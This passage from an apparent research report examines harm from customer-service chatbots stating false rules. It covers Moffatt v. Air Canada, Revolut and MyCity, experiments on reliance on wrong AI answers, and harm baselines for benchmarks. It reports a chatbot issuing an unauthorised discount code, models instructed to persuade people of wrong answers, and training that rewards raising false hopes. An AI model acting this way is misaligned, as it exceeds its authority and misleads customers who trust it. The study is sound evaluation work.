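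Moffatt's dispute is a clearer example. Moffatt applied on November 17, following the chatbot's instructions, and that application led to the emails and the tribunal claim. The award included nothing for the hours this took, and Moffatt hadn't claimed any expenses. In the UK cases, the ombudsman did set compensation for this kind of trouble, at £100 for Mr M and £425 for Ms F.

### The MyCity chatbot

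New York City's MyCity chatbot repeatedly gave false rules, but there is no evidence that anyone acted on them. The city launched it in fall 2023 to help business owners check local regulations, and reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), its answers would have led employers to take a cut of their workers' tips. The chatbot also suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, and that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids.

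Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged problems but left the chatbot online, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024). The city added disclaimers and improved some answers. Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced in January 2026 that he would scrap the chatbot to save money, and it was gone by February 4, nearly two years after the first report.

The Markup's coverage doesn't mention any business that followed the advice. Its reporters found the errors by questioning the chatbot themselves, so they learned what it told people but not what anyone did next.

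If a café owner had read the chatbot's answer and started keeping a share of the tips, her staff would have lost money first, with no reason to suspect a chatbot. She would have lost money only if somebody complained and she had to pay the tips back or pay a fine. The staff's loss wouldn't be reliance harm in the strict sense, because they weren't the chatbot's customers and hadn't seen its answer. A test that counted only the customer's own losses would score this advice as profitable.

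### Missed deadlines and abandoned claims

Moffatt's case is partly about a missed deadline, because Air Canada required the application before the end of the trip and the chatbot's answer gave Moffatt a reason to wait. None of the other cases depends on a deadline, and none involves a customer who gave up a valid claim. Their absence is weak evidence that such losses are rare, because some are very hard to discover.

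The lamp customer who is told "90 days" learns that this was wrong when the shop refuses her return. She may decide that she misremembered, or find that she has no copy of the chat, but she at least has something to complain about. If the agent wrongly tells her that the return period is over, she keeps the lamp and never learns that the shop would have taken it back.

Tan (2026), in *Complaints about online platforms often go nowhere*, makes the same argument about AI tools that advise people on small legal claims. Tan writes that a consumer who is wrongly told she has no claim will "simply walk away, and nobody ever finds out". People who can't afford a lawyer, she adds, are also the least likely to notice that the advice is wrong. She gives no count of such cases, which would be hard to count because they go unnoticed.

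How the errors in this section came to light is broadly consistent with her argument:

| Case | False rule compared with the true one | How the error came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada, bereavement fare | Too generous | The airline refused the refund |
| Revolut, dollar balance | Too generous | The customer saw that his dollars were untouched |
| Revolut, savings limit | Too generous | The customer's transfer exceeded the real limit |
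| Revolut, loyalty points | Too generous | The chatbot withdrew the figure when he asked about payment |
| MyCity | Too generous to businesses | Reporters tested the chatbot |
| Cursor, login policy | Too strict | Users discussed it in public and the co-founder denied it |
| Revolut, break fee | Too strict | A human agent corrected the chatbot |

In the first four cases, the customer acted on the false rule or asked for what it promised, and the truth came out. The two strict rules surfaced because someone at the company contradicted the bot. Cursor's users also all ran into the same fault in the same week, whereas a customer who hears a false refusal about one lamp has nobody to compare notes with. Seven cases chosen because they were public can't prove the pattern, but a search for complaints would probably miss false refusals more often than false promises.

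Customers who discover an error can still settle quietly. Air Canada offered Moffatt a $200 coupon, and if Moffatt had taken it, there might have been no claim and no published decision. Mr H, Mr M and Ms F all turned down Revolut's offers and then rejected the view of the ombudsman's investigator, so their complaints needed a final decision. Most people would probably not go that far over a £30 purchase.

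Australians also make some complaints that no ombudsman in the country can settle with a binding decision. Tan reports that the telecommunications ombudsman has received 1,780 complaints about online retailers, search engines and social media platforms since the start of 2023, all outside its jurisdiction. According to a consumer research centre she cites, four in five Australians had a problem with a digital service in a single year. That figure covers a wider range of problems, few of which will have involved a chatbot's false rule, but it suggests how small a share of problems reaches a complaints body.

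Lawyers keep returning to Moffatt, a dispute over $650, perhaps partly because so few decisions have been published. In October 2026, *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) used the case to discuss whether a company in South Africa is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers.

Complaint records also leave out people who heard a false rule but checked it first or didn't believe it. They had nothing to complain about, so the number of complaints can't show what share of people relied on a false rule.

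## How often do people act on a chatbot's wrong answer?

The *reliance rate* is the share of customers told a false rule who then act on it. Experiments can measure this rate, which complaint records lack, because the researchers know how many people got a wrong answer and can see what each person did next.

In an early experiment, reported in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 Americans to imagine running a delivery service and to choose the better SUV from each of five pairs. The better SUV was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and the others used a search tool, built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5, that answered in sentences. For the last pair, the researchers picked a car that the model tended to get wrong. The model gave its cargo space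 with the rear seats up instead of down, which made the roomier car look like the smaller one.

On that pair, 93% of the people with the search engine chose correctly, compared with 47% of those with the AI tool. On the four earlier pairs, both groups were right more than 90% of the time.

The tool gave 27 of its 51 users the wrong figure, and all 27 appear to have chosen the wrong car. None of them looked the figure up again, although it was oddly small for an SUV and each task allowed ten searches. The other 24 users got correct figures and chose the right car. So about half of all users chose the wrong car, but among those who saw the error, the share who relied on it was close to 100%. Nobody was buying a car, though, and everyone earned the same $4 whatever they chose.

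### Later experiments

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people logic puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer and let them consult a chatbot. On some puzzles, hidden instructions made the chatbot confidently give the tempting answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, because language models often invent them. In one study, a wrong AI answer appeared automatically beside each question.

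Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 questions on science, logic and probability. They then picked the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and told a language model to argue for the wrong answer in a chat of up to five minutes. Other students saw only a one-line hint with the wrong answer. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025), people set up security on a work laptop with help from a chatbot that gave bad advice on the last two of five tasks.

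| Task | People | Comparison | With a wrong AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an SUV | 90 | 7% chose wrongly with a search engine | 53% chose wrongly |
| Logic puzzles | 359 | 54% of answers were wrong without AI | 69% were wrong |
| Film details, no money at stake | About half of 853 | 38% of answers were wrong without AI | 92% were wrong |
| Science and logic questions | 420 | 17% switched to the wrong answer after a hint | 42% switched after a chat |
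| Laptop security | 15 | None | Bad advice followed in 16 of 30 tasks |

The comparison column matters most for the logic puzzles, because many people would have fallen for the same tempting wrong answers without the chatbot. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers 80% of the time, but access to it raised the share of wrong answers by only 14 percentage points. Since people consulted it on about half of the puzzles, that implies an increase of roughly 27 points on the puzzles where they did so.

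In the film study, much of the damage came from people who would otherwise have admitted they didn't know. Participants left 35% of the questions unanswered without AI and 1% with it. In an earlier study by Marcoccia and colleagues, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 when people could consult the AI, although its answers were nearly always wrong. A customer who is unsure of the return period might look it up, but she has less reason to once the service agent has told her "90 days".

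### Rejecting, doubting and trusting

The laptop study had only 15 participants, but of these experiments it comes closest to the experience of using a company's own chatbot. Lit and colleagues told participants that a new employer had supplied the chatbot to help them set up the laptop. Participants could change real settings on a Windows computer running inside the test, but had no internet access to check what the chatbot told them.

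Participants responded to the chatbot's bad advice in three ways. Some rejected it, including one who ignored a recommendation to use a three-letter password. Some trusted it, including one who turned off the screen lock because the chatbot said there was little risk. Others doubted the advice but followed it anyway. One of them, who had never configured a firewall, followed the chatbot's instructions despite reporting "little confidence" that they were correct.

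Participants reported trusting the chatbot in 11 of the bad-advice tasks and distrusting it in 17, yet they followed the advice in 16. The count of 16 is uncertain, because Lit and colleagues also write that eight people followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it, which would make 20 tasks. Either way, counting only the people who said they trusted the chatbot would have missed some who acted on its advice.

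People followed bad advice most often when it sounded sensible. Most objected to leaving a work computer unlocked, but several thought running two antivirus programs at once would give extra protection. The programs can actually interfere with each other. Accurate directions to the right Windows menu also made people trust the chatbot more, even when its advice about what to do there was bad. The agent in the lamp example earns trust in a similar way, by correctly changing the shipping address before it misstates the return period as a believable 90 days.

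### What raises or lowers the rate

People who already know the answer are harder to mislead. When Jones and colleagues chose questions on which students were least confident, the model persuaded 82% of those who had answered correctly to switch to the wrong answer, compared with 42% when students were most confident. The gap can't be attributed to confidence alone, because the two figures come from separate experiments and the unsure students would have switched about 40% of the time by chance. It still suggests that a customer who doesn't know the policy is easy to mislead.

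*AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested decisions about tutoring and found that professional experience helped only modestly. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors also got the answer wrong 66% of the time, and members of the public did so 75.5% of the time. Feeling knowledgeable may even reduce accuracy. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), when the chatbot's first answer was wrong, people who rated themselves as more familiar with the topic were less accurate, and so were people who trusted chatbots more.

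In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, students' trust in an assistant started high and fell only when they could see its mistakes. An assistant that had been wrong on all four previous questions persuaded 21% of students on the fifth if they had seen the correct answer after each one. If they hadn't, it persuaded 48%, about as many as an assistant with a perfect record. The lamp customer finds out about the mistake on day 45, when the shop refuses the return.

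Small financial incentives help people resist wrong answers a little. Shaw and Nave offered one group 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and immediately told them whether they were right. The share following the chatbot's wrong answers fell from 80% to 58%, but the design doesn't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Marcoccia and colleagues varied only the money, adding ten cents for a right answer and deducting ten cents for a wrong one. When AI answers appeared automatically, the stakes raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%, about half the 27% that people achieved without AI. A $120 lamp is worth more than a thousand times that ten-cent payment, so its owner might take more care, but these experiments don't show how much more.

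Time pressure made no clear difference in another experiment by Shaw and Nave. With a 30-second limit, participants followed 72% of the wrong answers they looked up, compared with 75% with no limit.

The evidence on whether wording matters is mixed. The chat that Jones and colleagues used was far more persuasive than the bare hint, perhaps because students who were sure of their answer needed a reason to give it up. People with no firm answer may not need a reason. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to save five others from a runaway trolley. When ChatGPT advised pushing, 70% agreed if it gave an argument and 77% if it gave none, a difference that could be due to chance. When it advised against pushing, about a quarter thought pushing was right,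 with or without an argument. Customers may also accept a stated return period without hearing a reason, though a return period is much simpler than a moral dilemma.

Warnings can work if they point to the doubtful part of an answer. In a second SUV experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues highlighted figures in red when the model had assigned them a low probability. On the pair where the tool tended to make mistakes, the share of people who chose correctly rose from 26% to 53% with red highlighting alone, and to 58% when green also marked higher-probability figures. Many of those who saw red searched again. But the method only works if the model assigns a low probability to its wrong figures, and a service agent might assign a high one to its wrong 90-day figure.

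A general warning is weaker protection. Jones and colleagues told students in advance that the adviser "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically, but the model still changed the minds of 42% of the students who had been most sure of a correct answer. The warning may have helped somewhat, but its effect is harder to judge because every student who chatted saw it. The disclaimers New York City added to its MyCity chatbot were more like this warning than the red highlighting.

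None of these experiments compares the same false statement from an official company channel and from a general chatbot. One of the laptop participants thought the employer's chatbot gave wrong advice but still rated its trustworthiness in the middle of the scale "because I was told to use it". Another wouldn't have expected any chatbot to represent an employer's security policy accurately. Knowing that an adviser is a machine doesn't necessarily make people harder to persuade. In a further experiment by Jones and colleagues, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

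### Believing, intending and acting

The lamp customer believes the false rule if she thinks the shop will take the lamp back on day 45. She intends to act on the rule if she plans to send the lamp back that week, and she acts on it when she lets day 30 pass because of it. Most experiments measure only one of these three. People can believe a statement without acting on it, and some of the laptop participants acted on a statement they didn't believe.

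*When Should I Trust This?* (2026), which tests labels that indicate how reliable a chatbot's answer is, measured belief by asking people how accurate they thought the answer was. Students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues went further and submitted an answer, but nothing in their lives depended on it. They also rated how likely they would be to follow the adviser in a real situation, which is closer to intention. Students who got no feedback noticed that the always-wrong assistant made more mistakes than the always-right one, but it persuaded them just as often on the last question.

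*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy and convincing than a human adviser, but their donations did not clearly differ. The experiment had 572 participants, including the human advisers. Each decision-maker chose how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize with a malaria charity, and the researchers promised to carry out the winner's choice. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, differences that could easily be due to chance.

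Maier and colleagues' results don't show that people ignore advice when real money is involved, because ChatGPT and the human advisers suggested almost the same amounts, about £36, and ChatGPT usually approved of what the person already wanted to do. The study also didn't test false advice, and a donation has no correct amount. But the results are a good reason not to treat a high trust rating as a high reliance rate.

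To learn how people act outside an experiment, researchers mostly have to ask them. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. Such reports cover real decisions, but people may misremember what they did or credit the advice for something they had already planned to do.

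People who believe a false answer are probably more likely to act on it when that means doing nothing. Moffatt had to spend more than $1,600 on flights to act on Air Canada's false rule. The lamp customer only has to put off a trip to the post office, and a customer wrongly told that her return period is over only has to give up on the return.

### Applying the results to a support chat

These experiments may understate how readily customers would believe a company's own chatbot. Customers have good reason to think a shop's chatbot knows the shop's return policy, but no special reason to trust a chatbot about cartoon turtles. They also can't work out the policy by reasoning, as they could the answer to a logic puzzle.

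Other differences suggest that real customers would follow a wrong answer less often than these participants did. Jones and colleagues told their model to persuade people by any argument it liked, including false ones, while a service agent that misstates a policy usually does so in passing. The students weren't allowed to look anything up, and the laptop participants couldn't. Real customers can read the policy page or phone the company, and they may have weeks to do so. They also stand to lose their own money, whereas many of the participants were students or people who take online studies for small payments, who may care less about being right.

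The closest experiment on official rules tested caseworkers rather than customers. Nava PBC, which built a chatbot to explain programme rules to caseworkers, describes a randomised trial in which 125 of them answered hypothetical client questions with or without AI suggestions. No one in the trial applied for or lost a benefit, and none of the other experiments asked people to give up a refund or a legal claim.

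None of these studies followed real customers after a company's chatbot told them a false rule, and there may be no public field study of this. The nearest results suggest that roughly 50% to 90% of customers would act on the false answer if they asked about a rule they didn't know and had to decide straight away. The laptop study is at the lower end of that range, the unsure students are near the upper end, and the rate among the SUV shoppers was higher still. Real money and easy checking could lower the figure below 50%. Even without them, the rate was 42% among students who were sure of the right answer.

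That range suits someone like Moffatt, who asked about bereavement fares because he was about to buy a ticket. It would be far too high for the lamp customer, who heard about the return period while changing her address. To use invented numbers, suppose an agent tells 1,000 such customers that they have 90 days, and 100 of them would like to return their lamp. If 70 of those believe the agent, and 30 of the 70 miss the real deadline because they think they have time, the reliance rate is 3%. The experiments mainly help estimate how many people would believe the agent. They have people choose immediately, so they provide little evidence of how many customers want to return a lamp or how many of those would put it off.

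## Which loss should count, and compared with what?

The reliance rate counts the customers who act on a false rule but doesn't measure what they lose. In the invented example, 30 of the 1,000 people who heard "90 days" missed the real deadline. Each lost a $120 refund but kept the lamp. A customer who sells hers for $40 is $80 worse off, while one who comes to like the lamp may have lost very little.

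These losses assume that the customer would otherwise have returned the lamp on time. That alternative is the *baseline*, the situation with which we compare her actual outcome:

harm = value of the baseline outcome − value of the actual outcome

The calculated harm from the same conversation can be $120 or zero, depending on the baseline. For simplicity, the lamp examples below treat an unwanted lamp as worthless.

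### A formula for harm

Many philosophers hold that an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this idea into a formula. For a list of possible outcomes, it is

h = Σ P(y*) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

Here y is what happened, and U is its value to the person. Each y* is a possible outcome if the agent had taken a chosen "default action" instead, and P(y*) is its probability, given everything known about the case. The max term sets the harm to zero wherever the person would have been no better off under the default action. A matching formula adds up the benefits, and the average change in the person's position equals expected benefit minus expected harm.

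Richens and colleagues illustrate the need for two formulas with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, but the first harms nobody, while 10% of all patients given the second die when they would have lived without it.

Averages can hide the same difference between service agents. Suppose one agent tells ten customers the truth. Another agent also serves ten customers, but costs one of them $120 by stating a false rule and gives another a $120 refund that the policy doesn't allow. Customers do equally well on average with either agent, but the second causes $12 of harm per customer.

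### Told the truth, told nothing or sent to a human

Richens and colleagues argue that no single default action suits every case, and they leave the choice to whoever is assessing the harm. If a doctor neglects a patient whom the guidelines say to treat, the natural comparison is with treating the patient. If a bystander with no duty of care does nothing, the comparison is with doing nothing, so by this measure the bystander caused no harm.

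A shop's service agent is more like the doctor, because explaining the shop's rules is part of its job. This is a reason to compare the lamp customer with someone who heard the true rule. But she never asked about returns, so the agent could also have said nothing or passed her to a colleague.

| Baseline | Assumption about the lamp customer | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Told the true rule | She returns the lamp by day 30 | $120 |
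| Told nothing | There is a 50% chance that she checks the rule and returns the lamp in time | $60 |
| Sent to a human | There is a 54% chance that the human gives the right rule and she returns the lamp in time | $64.80 |

The 50% is invented. The 54% comes from the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), for which auditors phoned the tax agency's staff 167 times with general questions. Answers about business tax were accurate 54% of the time, and answers about individual tax only 17%. Using 17% instead of 54% in the table would make the harm $20.40.

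A shop's returns policy is much simpler than tax law, so its staff should do better. But with a human baseline, the worse a company's staff are, the less harm its AI appears to cause. This baseline is useful for deciding whether to replace the staff, but it is a poor measure of what a customer lost by being told a false rule when they were entitled to the true one.

The human baseline should also include the customer's time. The auditors' calls averaged 50 minutes, including 32.6 minutes of waiting for someone to answer. At an assumed $20 an hour, that time is worth about $17, which is small compared with the price of a $120 lamp but more than the price of a $10 one.

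Choosing between truth and silence as the comparison is harder. Suppose the customer would have left the lamp in its box until day 45 if nobody had mentioned returns. The false rule then cost her nothing compared with silence, but $120 compared with the truth, because a correct reminder would have prompted her to act. UK pension disputes use the truth as the comparison. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2025) reports that the Pensions Ombudsman asks whether the person relied on the statement, whether that was reasonable, and whether they "would have acted differently if told the correct position".

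A benchmark should compare the customer's outcome with what would have happened if the agent had stated the true rule, because its designer already has the written policy and can rerun the conversation with that rule in it. If the agent volunteered the false rule, it is also worth reporting what would have happened if the agent hadn't mentioned the rule at all. The customer may have been no worse off than if the agent had discussed only the shipping address.

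Comparing the customer's position with what the agent promised would be a mistake. Revolut's chatbot told Mr M that his points were worth £1,119 when they were worth £22.38, but he didn't lose the £1,096.62 difference, because he was never going to have it. The Isle of Man Government's *Misleading or inaccurate information*, a guide to the Pensions Ombudsman's approach, makes the same point about overstated pensions.

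One of its cases shows how much the two amounts can differ. A public-sector worker resigned from an £80,000 job after receiving a quote that overstated her pension by £1,472 a year. The ombudsman found that she would have stayed if she had known the true figure, partly because she had turned down an earlier, lower offer. By the time she discovered the error, someone else had her job, and she could find only work that paid £26,000. She was short of what the quote promised by £1,472 a year and part of a lump sum, but compared with staying in her job, she had lost £54,000 a year in salary, offset by her pension and a £45,000 payment for resigning. The parties agreed to raise her pension to the promised level.

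*Counterfactual harm* defines harm by comparing two outcomes. A rival definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) adds a fixed "default utility", a level of wellbeing that the person could normally expect, and counts an outcome as harm only if it falls below that level. In an example from *Quantifying Harm* (2022), diners at a restaurant customarily tip 20%, so a waiter who gets 20% suffers no harm, even if the diner could have given more.

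The two definitions give different results for the Revolut customer who was told that she owed £55 to leave her plan, a fee the company had waived. If she had paid it and the default is Revolut's normal contract, she would have suffered no harm, because the contract allows the fee. Compared with the truth, she would have lost £55. The comparison with the truth works better here because the waiver was the company's actual rule at the time.

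### How much did Moffatt lose?

The Civil Resolution Tribunal held that damages should leave Moffatt as well off as "if the misrepresentation had not been made". That could mean as well off as if Moffatt had been told nothing, or as if Moffatt had been told the truth. To calculate the damages, the tribunal subtracted what the two flights would have cost at the bereavement fare of $380 each way, plus taxes and charges, from what Moffatt had paid.

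| | Paid | Due at the reduced fare | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver to Toronto | $794.98 | $464.23 | $330.75 |
| Toronto to Vancouver | $845.38 | $505.25 | $340.13 |
| Total from the line items | $1,640.36 | $969.48 | $670.88 |
| Total in the decision | $1,630.36 | $979.48 | $650.88 |

The decision contains two $10 arithmetic errors. It adds the two ticket prices to $1,630.36 instead of $1,640.36, and it puts the reduced outbound fare at $474.23, although the fare's components add up to $464.23. Both errors favoured the airline, so Moffatt received $20 too little. Rivers also wrongly changed Moffatt's estimate from $880.36 to $870.36, although Moffatt had added up the tickets correctly.

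The method fits a customer who hears the true rule, applies before flying, and gets the discount. It assumes that Air Canada would have approved the application in time for a flight the next day, which nobody proved. Rivers accepted $380 as the fare, but that doesn't show that the approval would have come in time.

Rivers found that Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute at full fare, which suggests a different baseline, someone who stays at home and keeps the $1,640.36. The loss is then the price of the tickets minus whatever the trip was worth to Moffatt, who did get to Toronto.

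Moffatt's choices put limits on that value. He chose to travel expecting the reduced fare, so the trip was worth at least $969.48 to him. He wouldn't have gone at full fare, so it was worth less than $1,640.36. The loss was therefore more than zero and at most $670.88. The upper limit is the same if he would have taken a later, cheaper flight, because he preferred the immediate trip at the reduced fare to any alternative. The limit rises to $880.36 if he believed the $380 included taxes, as his calculation assumed.

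The other baselines give a wider spread:

| Baseline | What Moffatt does | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| True rule, discount available | Applies first and flies for $969.48 | $670.88 |
| True rule, discount unavailable | Doesn't take the last-minute flights | Above $0, up to $670.88 |
| Told nothing | Finds the true rule, or buys the tickets without finding it | $0 to $670.88 |
| Sent to a human who doesn't mention the deadline | Buys the same tickets and applies too late | $0 |

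The last row appears to match Moffatt's phone call to the airline. If that call is typical of what customers hear from Air Canada's staff, the chatbot did no damage that the staff would have prevented.

The timing of the application also complicates the calculation. Moffatt applied the day before the flight home, and the airline's web page ruled out only requests made after travel was complete. The decision doesn't address whether the second flight still qualified. If it did, the false rule cost Moffatt only the $330.75 on the outbound flight, and the rest of the loss came from the airline's refusal to apply its own policy. A simulation would need to separate these two causes, because accurate information in the chat would prevent only the loss caused by the false rule.

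### From a false statement to a legal claim

Moffatt won a claim for negligent misrepresentation. UBC Wiki's *Torts/Negligence Misrepresentation* traces the claim's five elements to *Queen v. Cognos*, a 1993 decision of Canada's Supreme Court. A benchmark could supply evidence for some of these elements.

| Element | What Rivers found | What a test would need |
|---|---|---|
| A duty of care | An airline owes one to its customer | A scenario in which the agent speaks for the company |
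| An untrue or misleading statement | The chatbot misstated when customers could apply | The transcript and the written policy |
| Negligence | Air Canada didn't take reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy | Evidence of how the company built, tested and monitored the agent |
| Reasonable reliance | Moffatt had no reason to doubt the chatbot | The customer's action, the reason for it, and the warnings and correct information within reach |
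| Resulting damage | $650.88 | Prices, deadlines and a baseline |

Existing benchmarks can cover the first two. Negligence depends on the company's conduct before the conversation, so one episode can't prove it, although repeated false statements of the same rule across many runs would be evidence of poor testing. Reasonable reliance is the hardest to reproduce, because someone has to judge what a sensible customer would have checked.

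When Rivers rejected Air Canada's argument about the linked page, he added that the airline hadn't explained why that page was "inherently more trustworthy" than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one against the other. That reply is strong when both statements come from the same company, but it would be weaker if the customer had read the correct rule before asking the chatbot.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is also only one decision by a small-claims tribunal. Hedley (2024) told fellow private-law scholars in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* that the decision analysed the problem "only rather superficially". The lawyer Barry Sookman asked in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI "when you know they can be unreliable".

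A German court has since rejected a similar argument. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a case in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm against Aesthetify, a cosmetic-treatment company whose chatbot falsely called its two doctors specialists. The company argued that people know chatbots make mistakes and would look at the doctors' accurate profiles on its website. The judges found no basis for assuming that consumers make such checks. They wrote that many people trust a computer's answer more because they think machines make fewer mistakes than humans.

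The experiments on wrong AI answers broadly support the judges on this point. But the Hamm case was about unfair competition, and the consumer organisation that brought it didn't have to show that any patient had lost money. The court also did not decide what would happen if a user had drawn out the false answer with leading questions. DLA Piper notes that the case is still on appeal.

A Chinese court reached the opposite result about a general-purpose chatbot. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), a Mr Liang asked an app about university admissions and got false information about a campus. When he objected, the app promised him 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong and suggested that he sue. He sued for 9,999 yuan, and in December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court held that he couldn't reasonably treat the app's promise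 as a commitment by its developer, which had displayed clear warnings that answers might be inaccurate.

The difference between the chatbots probably matters more than the difference between the countries. The Hangzhou court thought it unrealistic to expect a developer to verify answers on every subject, but a shop's agent only has to get a few pages of the shop's own policy right, and the shop can correct those pages.

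Warnings could still change the result in a case like the lamp customer's. Jasper Wong, writing in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, thinks English courts would consider both what a provider says its chatbot can do and the warnings it displays. He doubts that a general disclaimer would remove all responsibility, because it wouldn't do so for a human who gave detailed professional advice for a fee.

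A benchmark should count a customer's loss whether or not it was reasonable for her to believe the agent, and record which it was. A customer who spends money because she believed an absurd promise has still lost the money, although whether she was careless affects who should pay. The test could record whether she saw a warning, whether the correct rule was one click away, and whether she pressed the agent for the answer she wanted. It could then report the harm with and without the cases where the customer's belief may have been unreasonable.

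### Did the customer make a bad decision?

A customer can decide sensibly and still lose money. If a shop's agent is right 99 times out of 100 and nothing distinguishes the false answer from the others, believing the agent is a good policy. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to measure how well people decide when to follow an AI.

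Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when its recommendation differs from the person's own. The reliance rate used here instead covers only false rules and includes customers who had no opinion beforehand. Guo and colleagues then compare the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

Suppose 100 customers each disagree with a service agent about a rule. The agent is right in 80 cases and the customer in 20, and each wrong choice costs $120. Always following the agent would cost the group $2,400, and never following it would cost $9,600. The better of these two results is the "rational baseline". The "rational benchmark" is the result for an ideal group, which would follow the agent only in the 80 cases where the agent is right, and lose nothing, if there were enough clues to tell which answers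 are false.

Now suppose the customers follow the agent 90 times and reject ten answers, of which five were correct. They make 20 mistakes and lose $2,400. An ideal group that also rejected ten answers would reject only false ones, make ten mistakes, and lose $1,200. Guo and colleagues split the shortfall into two parts, each divided by the $2,400 gap between the baseline and the benchmark:

- Reliance loss comes from following the agent too often or too rarely: ($1,200 − $0) / $2,400 = 0.5.
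- Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases: ($2,400 − $1,200) / $2,400 = 0.5.

The total of 1 means these customers did no better than if they had believed everything. Making them more suspicious would remove at most half of the loss. Removing the rest would require a better way of spotting false answers, such as the red highlighting that helped people choose SUVs.

In real data, the second kind of loss can be much larger. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal but lost little by doing so. They lost far more by following it on the wrong questions.

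The method scores errors by the loss they cause, and a customer-service benchmark should too. But it measures how well the customer decides, not how much harm the agent's statement does. If no clue separates true answers from false ones, even an ideal customer can do no better than follow the agent every time. The method's baseline and benchmark are then equal, so it has no gap to divide by and no bad decision to measure, even though the lamp customer in that position has lost $120.

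### Gains, refunds, time and unused advice

A false rule can help a customer. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a chatbot that let a customer negotiate an 80% discount and issued a code for it, although it had no authority to do so. The customer paid a deposit on a large order, but the owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, which left the customer roughly where they began. If the owner had honoured the code, the customer would have gained and the business would have lost.

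A benchmark should record such a gain as a benefit, separately from other customers' losses. It should also record the company's loss, because otherwise an agent could improve its score by giving away stock. It should record losses to outsiders too, such as the café staff who would lose their tips if their employer believed the MyCity chatbot.

Refunds need separate entries too. Air Canada's payment cut Moffatt's remaining financial loss from $670.88 to $20. The airline paid $812.02 in damages, interest and fees, but it had already collected $670.88 more than it would have at the reduced fare. Its recorded loss, compared with telling the truth and granting the discount, should therefore be $141.14, before counting its employees' time.

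The customer's loss before any refund better measures the agent's error, because whether she gets a refund depends on how persistent she is and where she lives. DLA Piper found no similar case decided in the United States. A 2025 California law stops companies from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still dispute causation or argue that the customer was partly at fault. The loss after any refund is also worth reporting because it shows who ended up paying.

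Time and distress are real losses, but they are hard to convert into money. Moffatt got $36.14 in interest for the delay and nothing for the months of emails. In the pension case, the scheme offered £500 for distress, and the ombudsman thought £1,000 was appropriate for the same disruption. A simulated customer's claim to be upset isn't evidence of distress, so a test would do better to report hours spent, messages sent and days without money. Anyone who wants a single total can then choose an hourly rate and state it.

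A false rule causes no reliance harm if nobody acts on it. In another case in the Isle of Man guide, a Mr T received an inflated quote for transferring his pension but learned of the error before he transferred anything or gave up his job. He had no financial loss to recover, but the scheme offered him £1,500 for distress, which the ombudsman considered sufficient. According to Sixth Tone, the court in the Hangzhou case noted that the false information hadn't affected Liang's later decisions.

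Even when a customer ignores the agent's false statement, the agent has misstated the policy, and the next customer may believe it. The Hamm court prohibited Aesthetify's false claims without identifying any patient who had relied on them. A benchmark can likewise fail the agent on policy faithfulness while recording a loss of $0 for the customer who ignored it.

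## How could a simulated customer act after the conversation?

A benchmark can measure a loss only if the customer can act after the agent's last message. The closest existing method is *hindsight simulation*, which adds a purchase and its outcome to the end of a conversation. It was designed to train chatbots, so it needs changes before it can test a service agent.

### Hindsight simulation

Companies often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People usually rate the chatbot as soon as the conversation ends, before they know whether the advice was good. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) suspected that this timing rewards chatbots for raising false hopes.

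Their main experiment takes place in a simulated shop. In the talking phase, a language model plays a customer with one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks the shop's chatbot about three products. Only the chatbot can see the products' features. In the acting phase, the customer buys one of the three or leaves. If she buys, she then learns whether the product meets her requirement. Her utility, a measure of how well she did, is:

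- 0 if she buys nothing
- −1 if she buys a product that fails the requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid

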